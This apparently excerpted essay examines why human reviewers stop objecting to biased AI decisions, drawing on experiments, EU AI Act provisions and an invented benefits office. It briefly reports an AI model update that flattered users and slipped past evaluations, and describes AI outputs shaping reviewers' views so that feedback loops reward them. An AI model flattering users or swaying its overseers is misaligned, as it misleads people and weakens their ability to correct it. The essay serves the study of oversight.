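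One exploratory result suggests that people resist an AI's bias more when they notice it. Some participants later said that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them. When the extreme bias matched stereotypes, their choices differed from those made without AI by only 4 percentage points on average. When it reversed stereotypes, the difference was 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped bias was more obvious. If so, these people could resist a kind of discrimination they knew to look for, but not an unfamiliar kind.

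This result can be read in other ways. Participants may have seen the reversed bias and thought it fair to give candidates from disadvantaged groups a better chance at good jobs, in which case they disagreed with the researchers' standard. They also rated the AI's importance after choosing, so those who had resisted its advice may have called it unimportant for that reason. A study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence. It used AI recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on the AI less when they noticed its bias.

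Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test is a sorting task meant to measure automatic associations, in this case between race and status. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, although no individual comparison was statistically significant. Test scores did not predict choices. If the effect is real, a five-minute reminder of racial stereotypes was enough to change decisions. That would suggest people already had an ability they were not using, since five minutes is very little time to teach a new one.

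### When people know that the AI may discriminate

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre removed much of the uncertainty about whether people noticed the AI's errors. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, about half from human resources and half from banking. Each made twelve decisions about which of two applicants to hire or lend to.

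The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the researchers. The hiring professionals earned more if their applicant had added up many sums in five minutes, and the bankers earned more if theirs had repaid much of a loan. They could see each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income, and a score for motivation and confidence.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and 477 had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, explains that participants in the last group were told that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They were also shown how much weight it gave to each characteristic, so they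 did not have to infer the bias from a handful of decisions.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The following January, the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both findings need to be reported together, because the second alone could give the impression that overseers followed the AI closely.

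The AI's weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, and with the generic AI, they tended to favour men. The generic AI also tilted choices against Italians. If sex should not count, the professionals were already making an error before any AI advised them, though some people would defend a preference for women as a correction for discrimination elsewhere.

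The participants had been told about the bias, so a hidden flaw does not explain why the warning made so little difference. Some may not have taken the warning in. Afterwards, those who had used the generic AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair one. They may have forgotten what they read at the start, or they may have remembered it and not thought it unfair to use sex or nationality to predict performance.

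Good evidence supports that second reading. Gaudeul and colleagues asked everyone to state their preferences before they saw any recommendations. Only 17 percent called an applicant's sex irrelevant, and only 10 percent called nationality irrelevant. The professionals also disagreed widely about whether it was acceptable to choose people on either ground. Many of them therefore did not share the standard by which the researchers called the AI discriminatory. When they followed the generic AI, they may have been acting on moral views they already held.

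Some of the decisions that broke the equal-treatment standard were therefore consistent with the preferences people had stated earlier. But these preferences are an imperfect baseline, because preferences about sex did not reliably predict whom people chose without AI. A person may say she generally prefers men but still choose a particular woman. A judgment on the same pair of applicants before the advice would have been a better baseline, as it was with the cadets.

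The experiment is also poor evidence that people strongly defer to AI in what they believe, because the professionals mostly made their own choices even when it cost them money. The hiring professionals with the generic AI chose applicants who averaged 59.9 correct sums, while the applicants it recommended averaged 64.8. The fair AI's recommended applicants averaged 61.2. If only earnings mattered, people should have relied much more on both systems, and most on the generic one, which discriminated. But the extra correct sums don't excuse the discrimination if equal treatment also matters. Whether trust in the generic AI was calibrated therefore depends on what the reviewer is supposed to protect. The generic AI's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers trained the systems on data from the same pool of applicants and had no separate group to test them on.

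The two studies differ too much to show that professionals resist AI better than the public does. Wilson's participants chose between equally qualified candidates with little else to distinguish them, whereas the professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and age. The professionals had also recorded their own preferences first, which may have made them more likely to stick to those preferences, as writing down an answer did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

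### What the interviews add

Unlike Wilson and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre also asked people for their reasons. Thirteen professionals from the experiment volunteered for interviews and small workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

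This is the closest the two studies come to showing deference, because these people had a view of what was fair and let something else override it. But they were deferring to an employer more than to an AI. A caseworker like them would approve an unfair draft from a human colleague just as readily if she thought the agency wanted it.

The interviews cannot explain the choices in the experiment, where no employer was watching and the professionals were earning money for themselves. Thirteen volunteers are also too few to show how common the attitude is. To find out who deferred to the AI when making those choices, Gaudeul and colleagues would have needed to ask all the participants who received AI advice, in private, whether each recommendation was fair.

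The professionals also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some of them may have kept quiet about biased advice at work because nobody had told them that correcting unequal treatment was part of their job.

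## Finding the cause and choosing the remedy

Seven checks together can rule out most of the explanations for why the caseworker stopped objecting, though the supervisor can't identify the cause from any single observation. Their order matters because only the later checks reveal to the caseworker that she is being tested. Researchers have used similar checks separately, mostly on tasks with no moral content. Combining them to study moral errors is a proposal, and the worked figures again come from the invented benefits office.

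### Seven checks in order

The supervisor first checks whether the system has improved. A panel takes 200 drafts at random, before the caseworker sees them, and counts the unfair ones. It should find about ten if 5 percent are still unfair, as last year, or about two if the developer's repair cut the rate to 1 percent. If the supervisor concludes that the rate is still 5 percent when the panel finds five or more, and 1 percent when it finds fewer, the conclusion will be wrong about one time in 20 at worst. If the rate has not fallen, calibrated trust can't explain the missing flags, unless the caseworker used to object too readily.

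Next, the supervisor plants unfair drafts among the real ones. She pairs each with a fair draft that differs in one fact, such as the date on a hospital letter, to see whether the caseworker reacts to the unfairness or just to an unusual file. Someone has to intercept these drafts before they affect a real claimant. If the caseworker catches four-fifths of the unfair drafts, as she did with real errors last year, she has not become less watchful. If she catches far fewer, any of the explanations is still possible, because even a caseworker with a well-placed threshold would catch only half once the system has improved.

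For each planted error she approved, the supervisor then checks whether she opened the file. If she didn't, she cannot have seen the letter and dismissed it. She was either too busy to check or had decided, perhaps sensibly, not to. If she did open it, she may still have read it without taking it in.

The fourth check is a private answer, which she should give when she approves the draft. An outside researcher could collect it, but she may not trust a promise of secrecy. A coin toss can protect her better. For each approved draft, every reviewer in the office secretly tosses a coin, then answers "unfair" on heads whatever she thinks and answers honestly on tails. If 70 of 100 answers are "unfair", about 50 came from heads. The other 20 are real objections among about 50 honest answers, so reviewers privately object to around 40 percent of these drafts. Nobody can tell what any one reviewer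 thinks, so the method can reveal deference in action across an office but not in one caseworker.

The caseworker then takes the unaided test, reading complete files without drafts and saying what, if anything, concerns her. If she recognises the kind of unfairness she has been approving, she still has the ability to see it. If not, she may have lost that ability, never had it, changed her moral view or made little effort.

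The supervisor then repeats the test with a bonus for accuracy, both with and without drafts. If the caseworker does much better without a draft once there is a bonus, she was not trying before. When she has a draft, the bonus should bring out any objections she had kept to herself. It should change little if she trusts the system's judgment over her own, because she will expect following it to earn the bonus. If her moral view has changed, she can still earn the bonus by applying the panel's standard, as long as someone tells her that accuracy is judged by that standard.

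The agency should pay any bonus individually, because students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed more when their group could win a prize. It also shouldn't base the bonus on the percentage of correct decisions. With 50 unfair drafts in 1,000, a caseworker could score 95 percent by approving everything. If she still had last year's sensitivity, the best threshold for winning such a bonus would be 2.47, and she would catch only 16 of the 50 unfair drafts. If the agency considers a missed error 14 times as bad as a false flag, the bonus has to penalise it 14 times as heavily.

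The last check is to compare her threshold for objecting with the best one for the system's error rate and her own sensitivity. If hers is much too high, the supervisor can ask how many drafts in 1,000 she believes are unfair. If she says six when 50 are unfair, that suggests she trusts the system too much. If she says 50, she knows how common the errors are, and something else must be making her think it isn't worth objecting.

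The table shows the results to expect if there is only one cause. "Deference in belief" here means misplaced deference, because a caseworker who rightly defers to a better judge belongs under "calibrated trust".

| Cause | Unfair drafts in the sample | Reading the file | Private view of an unfair draft she approved | Unaided test | Reward, with the draft shown | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
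| Lost competence | As many as before | Reads it | Fair | Fails | Little change | May look normal or too high |
| Deference in belief | As many as before | Usually reads it | Fair, because the system must know | Passes | Little change | Too high |
| Deference in action | As many as before | Reads it | Unfair | Passes | Objects more | Too high |
| Calibrated trust | Few | Reads as often as the risk warrants | Fair, or unsure | Passes | Checks a little more | Close to the best |
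| Inattention | Any number | Skips or skims it | Fair, or unsure | Passes if she has time | Catches more | Looks too high until only the files she read count |
| Changed moral view | Any number | Reads it | Fair, for reasons she can defend | Fails by the panel's standard, passes by her own | Catches more if the panel's standard counts | Close to the best by her own standard |

Deference in belief and inattention are easy to confuse, because in both cases a caseworker may call the AI's draft fair in private and still pass the unaided test. Giving her a quiet morning to review the AI's drafts should help tell the two apart. If she was inattentive, she will catch more errors when she has time to read, but if she believes the system knows better, she will keep approving them.

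### Where the checks can mislead

The unaided test and the reward show what the caseworker can do when she knows someone is testing her. Planted errors test her in conditions closer to ordinary work, but only until she recognises one and starts looking for others.

Planted errors also raise the error rate the caseworker experiences. Suppose the system has been repaired and makes 10 unfair drafts in 1,000, so that her best threshold is 1.98. If the supervisor adds 40 planted errors, the caseworker meets 50, and her best threshold drops to about 1.17. If she adjusts to this, she will catch about 80 percent of the errors and look alert, but she will also send back about 120 sound drafts instead of 23, delaying payments to claimants.

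Planting only two errors would barely move the best threshold, to about 1.89, but two are far too few to judge one person by. Twenty caseworkers with two each would give the supervisor 40 results, enough for a reasonable estimate for the office as a whole. To learn about individuals, she would have to plant more errors and disturb the work more.

A single test also can't show that anyone has lost an ability. If nobody tested the caseworker before the system arrived, her old files may help. The supervisor could change the names in some claims she decided then, without AI drafts, and ask her to judge them again. If she now approves decisions she once judged unfair, her judgment has changed, but the supervisor still has to find out whether she lost an ability or adopted a different view.

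### Rebuilding judgment

An experiment on a task with no moral content suggests that regular practice without the AI, the obvious remedy for lost competence, may achieve little by itself. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. Each participant decided five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone.

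People who never had AI help were right 32 percent of the time on the last five cases, close to the 30 percent the researchers had found beforehand for unassisted people. They seem to have learned almost nothing from the earlier cases, on which they apparently got no correction. This fits Vallor's view that practice builds skill when someone more experienced corrects the learner. It also suggests that a caseworker with an AI-free day each week needs a colleague to go over what she missed.

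The other groups had a simulated AI that was right on 10 of the 14 cases. Some participants saw an ordinary explanation, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with the one predicted by a model of lay people's decisions. For example, an ordinary explanation might be that running suits someone who wants to lose weight. A contrastive one might add that pilates, the likely human choice, does less for that goal.

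On the last five cases, again without AI, people who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen ordinary ones. These figures are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The difference between ordinary explanations and no AI could be due to chance. The contrastive group's 15-point lead over the group without AI may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers describe excluding people with near-random scores only from the AI groups. That would not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

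The contrastive explanations did not help people resist the AI's mistakes, and both groups followed it 58 percent of the time when it was wrong. In those cases the explanation compared a poor choice with an even worse one, which made the AI's answer look good. An office could avoid this by using such explanations only in training, on old files whose answers a panel has confirmed. For example, a trainee who counted the missed interview against the claimant would read why the hospital letter matters more than the deadline she had relied on.

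How well this would work for fairness is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning in the same session and expect it to be weaker in tasks such as hiring, which offer less to learn along the way. People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking benefited more from contrastive explanations, reaching 52 percent compared with 42 percent for the rest. Participants' sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they had learned, so the agency should judge any such course by testing staff unaided, not by asking them whether it helped.

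### Helping people keep and voice their own view

If the caseworker defers in belief, the agency can have her record her own judgment before seeing the draft. Earlier studies summarised by Buçinca and colleagues found that people follow wrong advice less often when they have to decide first, though they like working this way less. Deutsch and Gerard's students also yielded far less after writing down an answer.

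The benefit of having people answer first depends on what they see next. One of Buçinca's groups answered first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice 59 percent of the time, no less often than the other groups. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own answer is especially persuasive. So if software shows the caseworker a counterargument as soon as she records that a draft is unfair, it could undo the effect of asking for her judgment.

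Berger and colleagues recommend having a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. This avoids that argument and may also help someone who defers in action. The caseworker gives her judgment without knowing what the system has decided, and any disagreement goes to a colleague automatically, so she doesn't have to contradict the system or fill in a correction form.

Whether the extra AI errors that this procedure lets through are acceptable depends on how often the AI is wrong. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it was right, the final decision was correct 10.4 percentage points more often with this procedure than with advice, but when it was wrong, the final decision was correct 11.9 points less often. In 1,000 cases, people would accept about 80 more correct answers and let through about 27 more errors. This is worthwhile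 only if letting an error through is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

In the benefits office, 95 percent of last year's drafts were sound. If the gains and losses there were the same size as in the datasets, the office would send back about 99 fewer sound drafts and let through six more unfair ones. The procedure would then break even with advice if letting through an unfair draft were about 17 times as bad as sending back a sound one. At 14 times as bad, the procedure would be slightly better. But none of the datasets concerned fairness, and a small change in these rates would reverse the result.

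The procedure also depends on people being able to judge cases alone. Berger and colleagues found that it beat advice by 8 points for the weakest third of decision-makers and by 1.9 points for the strongest third, but did worse than advice when the second person came from the weakest third. This remedy for deference would therefore be a bad choice for an office whose staff have lost their moral competence. An office with a few excellent reviewers could use them to settle disagreements, which arose in a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the dataset.

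Accountability can also change how people treat a machine's advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested 181 people on a simulated flight task and found that they made fewer errors from relying on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The evidence is old and the task had no moral content, but it shows that the agency needs to choose carefully what it holds people accountable for. A caseworker who has to justify every departure from the draft, but never an approval, has more reason to stay silent.

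If she fears reprisals, she needs a protected channel for her objections. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Anonymity reduced conformity only modestly in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and people who heard an AI's moral verdicts in the Sberbank study almost always wrote down the same answer they had given aloud. A channel will also do little if nobody responds to the objections.

### When the problem is attention, or there is no problem

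A caseworker who is too busy to read the files needs fewer of them, or fewer simultaneous duties, as the flight simulations suggest. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also describes research in which people who experienced rare failures during training checked the automation more thoroughly afterwards. A caseworker could similarly work through real unfair drafts that the office approved. Showing her only failures might make her think they are common, so the supervisor should also tell her how often they occur.

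If her trust is calibrated, the supervisor should leave her alone and keep auditing the system. Suppose the panel checks 50 random drafts a month and investigates whenever it finds at least two unfair ones. If 1 percent of all drafts were unfair, it would have a false alarm about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 5 percent, the panel would have a 72 percent chance of noticing in the first month and a 92 percent chance of noticing within two months. It would also need extra samples of small groups, such as people who have been in hospital.

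### The price of the wrong remedy

In the invented figures, the caseworker who has lost competence and the one who defers each catch 20 of the 50 unfair drafts. A supervisor who sees only these totals might tell both to speak up until they catch 40 again.

The instruction works for the person who defers, because she can still tell the drafts apart and only has to return to the threshold she used last year.

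The other caseworker's d′ has fallen to 0.905. To catch 40 unfair drafts, she has to lower her threshold to about 0.06 and object to almost anything that looks slightly worse than an average sound draft. She also flags about 451 of the 950 sound drafts. If each correction takes half a morning, the office needs about 225 mornings a year for these sound drafts, and nearly half of the claimants with fair decisions wait longer for no reason.

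She catches 20 more unfair drafts than before, but her false flags have risen by 334, from 117 to 451. The agency treats one missed error as being as bad as 14 false flags, so 20 more catches justify only 280 more false flags. By that measure, the instruction has made her work worse than if the supervisor had said nothing. The supervisor may not notice, because a reviewer looks conscientious when she catches four-fifths of the errors and objects all the time.

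### What European law and a new training framework cover

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

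These rules most directly address deference in action, since they give the caseworker the power to overrule a draft. They do less about the reasons she might not use that power, such as a manager who resents corrections. An agency could, however, treat protection from that manager as part of the necessary support.

Article 14 relies mainly on awareness of automation bias to counter inattention and deference in belief. Awareness may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the AI they had been warned about as often as others followed the fair one. Necessary support could also include enough time to read the files, but neither article limits a reviewer's workload.

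Article 14 focuses on whether overseers understand the system, but a caseworker could know exactly how it works and still lack the moral competence to notice why a hospital letter matters. Article 26 sets a general requirement for competence, which could include moral competence, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test overseers or keep them in practice. Article 14 also doesn't specify what an agency should do when an overseer's moral views change. It leaves room for calibrated trust because it requires oversight to match the system's risks and context, so an agency could justify lighter checks where errors are rare and do little harm.

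Article 14 has one stronger safeguard, for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. This differs from Berger's procedure because either person can block the AI's answer. If the benefits office used it with two deferring caseworkers who each independently catch 20 of the 50 unfair drafts, together they would catch 32 but would also send back about 23 sound drafts instead of 12. That would suit an agency that cares much more about missing unfair drafts than about sending back sound ones, though it would have to pay for nearly every draft to be read twice. The gain would be smaller if both caseworkers overlooked the same kinds of unfairness.

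None of this binds the benefits agency yet. The amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the duties covering systems listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits.

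The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. The Commission has a confidential reporting tool, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people who use it should get an acknowledgement within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The tool may suit an employee who discovers that her agency has given overseers no power to overrule the system. It doesn't help a caseworker who thinks one draft is unfair but lawful, and it is too slow for the man in hospital, who can't wait three months for his payments.

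Training could address lost competence more directly. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a course that teaches people to identify ethical issues in an AI system and link them to standard requirements such as fairness or human oversight. They also learn to choose measures that address the issues and to reason about conflicts between requirements. In a three-hour session, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case and then compare conclusions with other groups.

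The first and last of these skills resemble the noticing and judging that a caseworker needs. In early pilots, participants had trouble linking the issues they identified to a requirement, another sign that people can notice a problem without being able to say what kind it is. But the course is for researchers, engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students, and its exercises concern whole systems and projects. Participants also have a checklist that suggests where to look, which a caseworker reading a forty-page file doesn't have.

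The course could still indirectly help a caseworker who defers in action. An engineer who has taken it may be more likely to design a correction form that takes a minute instead of half a morning, and that would help her more than taking the course herself. The exercises also ask people to defend their priorities to others who disagree. A similar discussion in the benefits office could reveal that a colleague now believes in strict deadlines. The office could then debate whether she is right instead of sending her to relearn a skill she still has.

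## How one cause turns into another, and what silence does to the correction of AI values

The supervisor can use the seven checks to find out why the caseworker is silent now, but the reason may be different a year later. By then, a caseworker who only deferred may have lost her moral competence, and one whose trust was warranted may still trust a system that has got worse. Her silence can also affect later versions of the system if a developer counts her approvals as evidence that the system's drafts are fair.

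### From deference to lost ability

A caseworker who defers to an AI decides fewer cases herself, and Vallor argues that moral skill fades without practice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance from overdependence. Overreliance is a single failure, such as accepting one wrong output, while overdependence is a lasting pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur alone, so a caseworker who approves one unfair draft is not necessarily losing a skill. But the two can reinforce each other, and both can lead to deskilling.

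Losing a skill to a machine is often harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, a narrow skill that calculators perform almost without error. Language models are not yet that reliable, and people use critical reasoning for nearly everything, including deciding when to trust a model. People whose reasoning has weakened may therefore get worse at noticing that they rely on the AI too much.

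Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They answer the objection that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas people using an AI agent have to authorise actions while it works through a long plan. The caseworker's job is between the two, since she authorises a finished decision but can take her time over it.

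Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. They suggest that delegating tasks can leave people more room for judgment, so that they lose technical skills but gain moral ones. They concede that a narrow skill may still fade if people always hand it over first, and they know of no sure way to prevent this. In the benefits office, that skill might be checking the dates on letters.

This first transition is plausible for moral judgment but has not been shown. Žnidarič and colleagues found that writing on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. The closest measurement is still the endoscopists' lower detection rate, which does not concern moral judgment.

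### When deferring becomes the sensible choice

Suppose the caseworker's d′ has fallen from 2 to 0.1, so she can barely tell unfair drafts from sound ones. The system still produces 50 unfair drafts in 1,000, and a missed error is still 14 times as bad as a false flag. As before, β is about 1.36, and its natural logarithm is 0.305. Her best threshold is now

λ* = 0.1/2 + 0.305/0.1 ≈ 3.10

Only about one sound draft in 1,000 leaves an impression that strong, and unfair drafts do so only slightly more often. On average she would flag 0.9 sound drafts and 0.07 unfair ones per 1,000, fewer than one in total. Almost all 50 unfair drafts go through, but any other threshold would give a worse result on average.

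If the caseworker knew that she was getting worse, she would flag more drafts at first and later nearly stop. Last year she flagged 157. With a d′ of about 0.9, her best response is to flag around 230. At 0.5 the best number is about 200, at 0.2 about 50, and at 0.1 almost none. A supervisor might take the final drop as a sign that someone had fixed the system.

At a d′ of 0.1, a reviewer can barely tell unfair drafts from fair ones, so the draft in front of her should have almost no effect on her decision. If 8 percent of drafts were unfair instead of 5, her best policy would change from flagging almost none of them to flagging about 97 percent. The change comes where one draft in 15 is unfair, because at that point flagging everything does as much harm as flagging nothing. She has to rely on the system's record, which someone else has to measure for her.

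The arithmetic shows that lost ability can make deference sensible. People who lose ability may plausibly come to defer for that reason, but the formula assumes that the caseworker knows how much ability she has lost. Someone who has stopped noticing unfairness may feel as confident as ever. Self-doubt could also make people defer even if their judgment is good, as Ikeda's results suggested.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) extends this reasoning to all of human life. As AI gets better at making decisions, people hand over more of them, until deciding for themselves only leads to worse results. Their skills then decline, and institutions start to prefer the AI's decisions to human ones. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interest.

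This is a conjecture about AI far more capable than people, and it assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests. Krook thinks the loss of autonomy would be a grave harm even then. But people who could no longer judge decisions for themselves would struggle to tell whether the AI still served their interests.

### Trust that nobody measures again

Calibrated trust is specific to one system, use and reviewer. If any of these changes and nobody measures again, the trust may no longer be warranted.

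An AI system can get worse without its developer's tests detecting it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users excessively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations had not caught the problem before the release. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained. People can easily spot flattery in their own conversations, but a caseworker may see no sign that an AI's drafts about hospital stays have become less fair.

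A change of use can be just as hard to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models' versatility can create an illusion that they are good at everything. An agency whose system handles housing claims well might extend it to disability claims and expect it to work equally well there.

In the invented figures, the caseworker with calibrated trust made 28 flags when 10 drafts in 1,000 were unfair. Suppose an update brings back the old fault, so that 50 are unfair, and she keeps her threshold. She catches 25 unfair drafts and still sends back about 23 sound ones. Her flags rise to 48, which might alert the supervisor. But if her d′ has fallen from 2 to about 0.9, she catches only seven unfair drafts and makes 30 flags in all. The log looks almost the same as before the update, although she now approves 43 unfair drafts instead of five.

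The OpenAI case shows that a system can change in this way. It is plausible that reviewers often fail to adjust their trust when it does. It is conjecture that there is a full cycle in which deference erodes reviewers' ability, their lost ability justifies more deference, and nobody notices when the system gets worse.

### How objections reach a developer

Human objections can help correct an AI's values through ratings and comparisons, user reports, and reviews of written principles.

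Ratings and comparisons matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare an AI's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the AI to produce outputs that this model scores highly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model lets developers assess far more outputs than people could rate. It can also spread the raters' mistakes, since biases in their comparisons easily pass into the final AI, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

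Users can send a complaint or click a thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that the failed GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. Developers also write principles for their models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company starts from one such document, the Model Spec, and uses signals such as these clicks to teach its models how to apply it. People who revise such a document need to hear where it has led to bad outputs.

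The caseworker's approvals affect training only if the agency or its supplier passes them on. If they do, a developer who sees few flags has to decide what the low number means. An approval is evidence that a draft is fair only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve an unfair one. This table applies that test to the invented figures.

| Reviewer | Unfair drafts among all drafts | Unfair drafts among those she approves |
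|---|---|---|
| Last year | 5% | 1.2% |
| Deference | 5% | 3.1% |
| Lost competence, with d′ at 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Calibrated trust | 1% | 0.5% |
| Changed moral view, by the panel's standard | 5% | 3.5% |
| Changed moral view, by her own standard | 2% | 0.5% |

### Where the missing objections can come from

If the caseworker defers only in action, she still forms the judgments she doesn't report. Last year she flagged 40 unfair drafts and this year only 20, so she is holding back about 20 objections that a developer could ask for. How the developer asks affects the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that a different interface or different training can change the preferences people express, even when the underlying reward stays the same. Working conditions may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that raters are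 typically paid workers in managed production systems, and proposes testing whether their condition while rating distorts the data. It doesn't claim that such distortion has affected any particular model.

If the caseworker defers in belief, she no longer holds the objection, but she might form one if the developer collected her judgment before showing her the AI's. Otherwise her approval mostly repeats the AI's verdict, and the developer learns little more from a thousand such approvals than from one. If deference does erode ability, developers also have limited time to ask, because in five years she may no longer be able to make a judgment she could make now.

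When a caseworker has lost moral competence, asking her in private or paying her more will not produce the judgment, so it has to come from elsewhere. The office's decisions from before it adopted the AI system show how caseworkers treated missed interviews, but they also reflect the prejudices of their time and don't cover new kinds of claim.

Claimants know facts that the reviewer overlooks, such as a hospital stay, but they have a stake in the outcome and many never appeal. Staff at offices that use AI less could judge the same files. Those staff may also differ from the caseworker in age, training or politics, so a disagreement would not prove that AI had weakened her judgment. It would still give the developer an objection to investigate.

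When reviewers' trust is calibrated, a low number of flags is evidence that the AI does well. In the table, only one approved draft in 200 is unfair. A developer who discounted this evidence could "correct" a system that was already fair. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an AI less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. But disagreement also falls when the AI improves, so the developer also needs the planted errors and audits they recommend.

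### When the AI's influence returns as approval

A changed moral view is the hardest case for a developer to recognise, because the reviewer sincerely approves. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot shifted people's views. If people like these later rated an AI's outputs, the developer would record their approval as independent human opinion, even though an AI had helped form it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested something close to this with 410 online workers. They labelled excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccine decisions in New York, with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels that a language model had suggested.

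Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the labels of people who had worked alone. The same output scored 0.79 when they graded it against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

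The suggestions also made New Yorkers appear to rely more on data when deciding about vaccines. People who worked alone found four excerpts in which someone did this, while people who saw the suggestions found 19. This second group did not rush, failed basic checks of their understanding no more often than the others, and reported feeling more confident.

The task was subjective but not moral, so the suggestions may sometimes have been better than the workers' own ideas. Schroeder and colleagues used the labels to evaluate a model and did not train one on them. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could mistake an AI's influence on its reviewers for an improvement in the AI. The workers' immediate agreement looks more like deference than a lasting change of view, but the developer would see the same labels in both cases.

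Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the developer trains the AI on those approvals. The AI then produces more such summaries, which make careful review less likely. The evidence for this loop is mixed.

Sharma and colleagues examined a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They found that users gave higher than average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it.

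Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward an AI for taking over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited this behaviour and used a standard preference model to choose among up to 32 responses to each. Selecting the preferred responses did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. This is some evidence against a runaway loop, but it also means ordinary preference training did not correct the problem.

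Better records of where opinions come from could help when the same opinion returns several times. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two language models to use information about each report's origin. When the models received the same evidence repeatedly, their beliefs drifted about 90 percent less after eight relays than those of ordinarily trained models. But someone has to supply the origins, and a caseworker may not know how much of her belief in strict deadlines came from a year of reading the system's reasons.

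Her changed view may also be right. If the AI persuaded her with a good argument, throwing out her rating would discard a considered moral judgment. A developer could instead keep the rating but not count it as independent confirmation of the AI's view.

### Many raters and written principles

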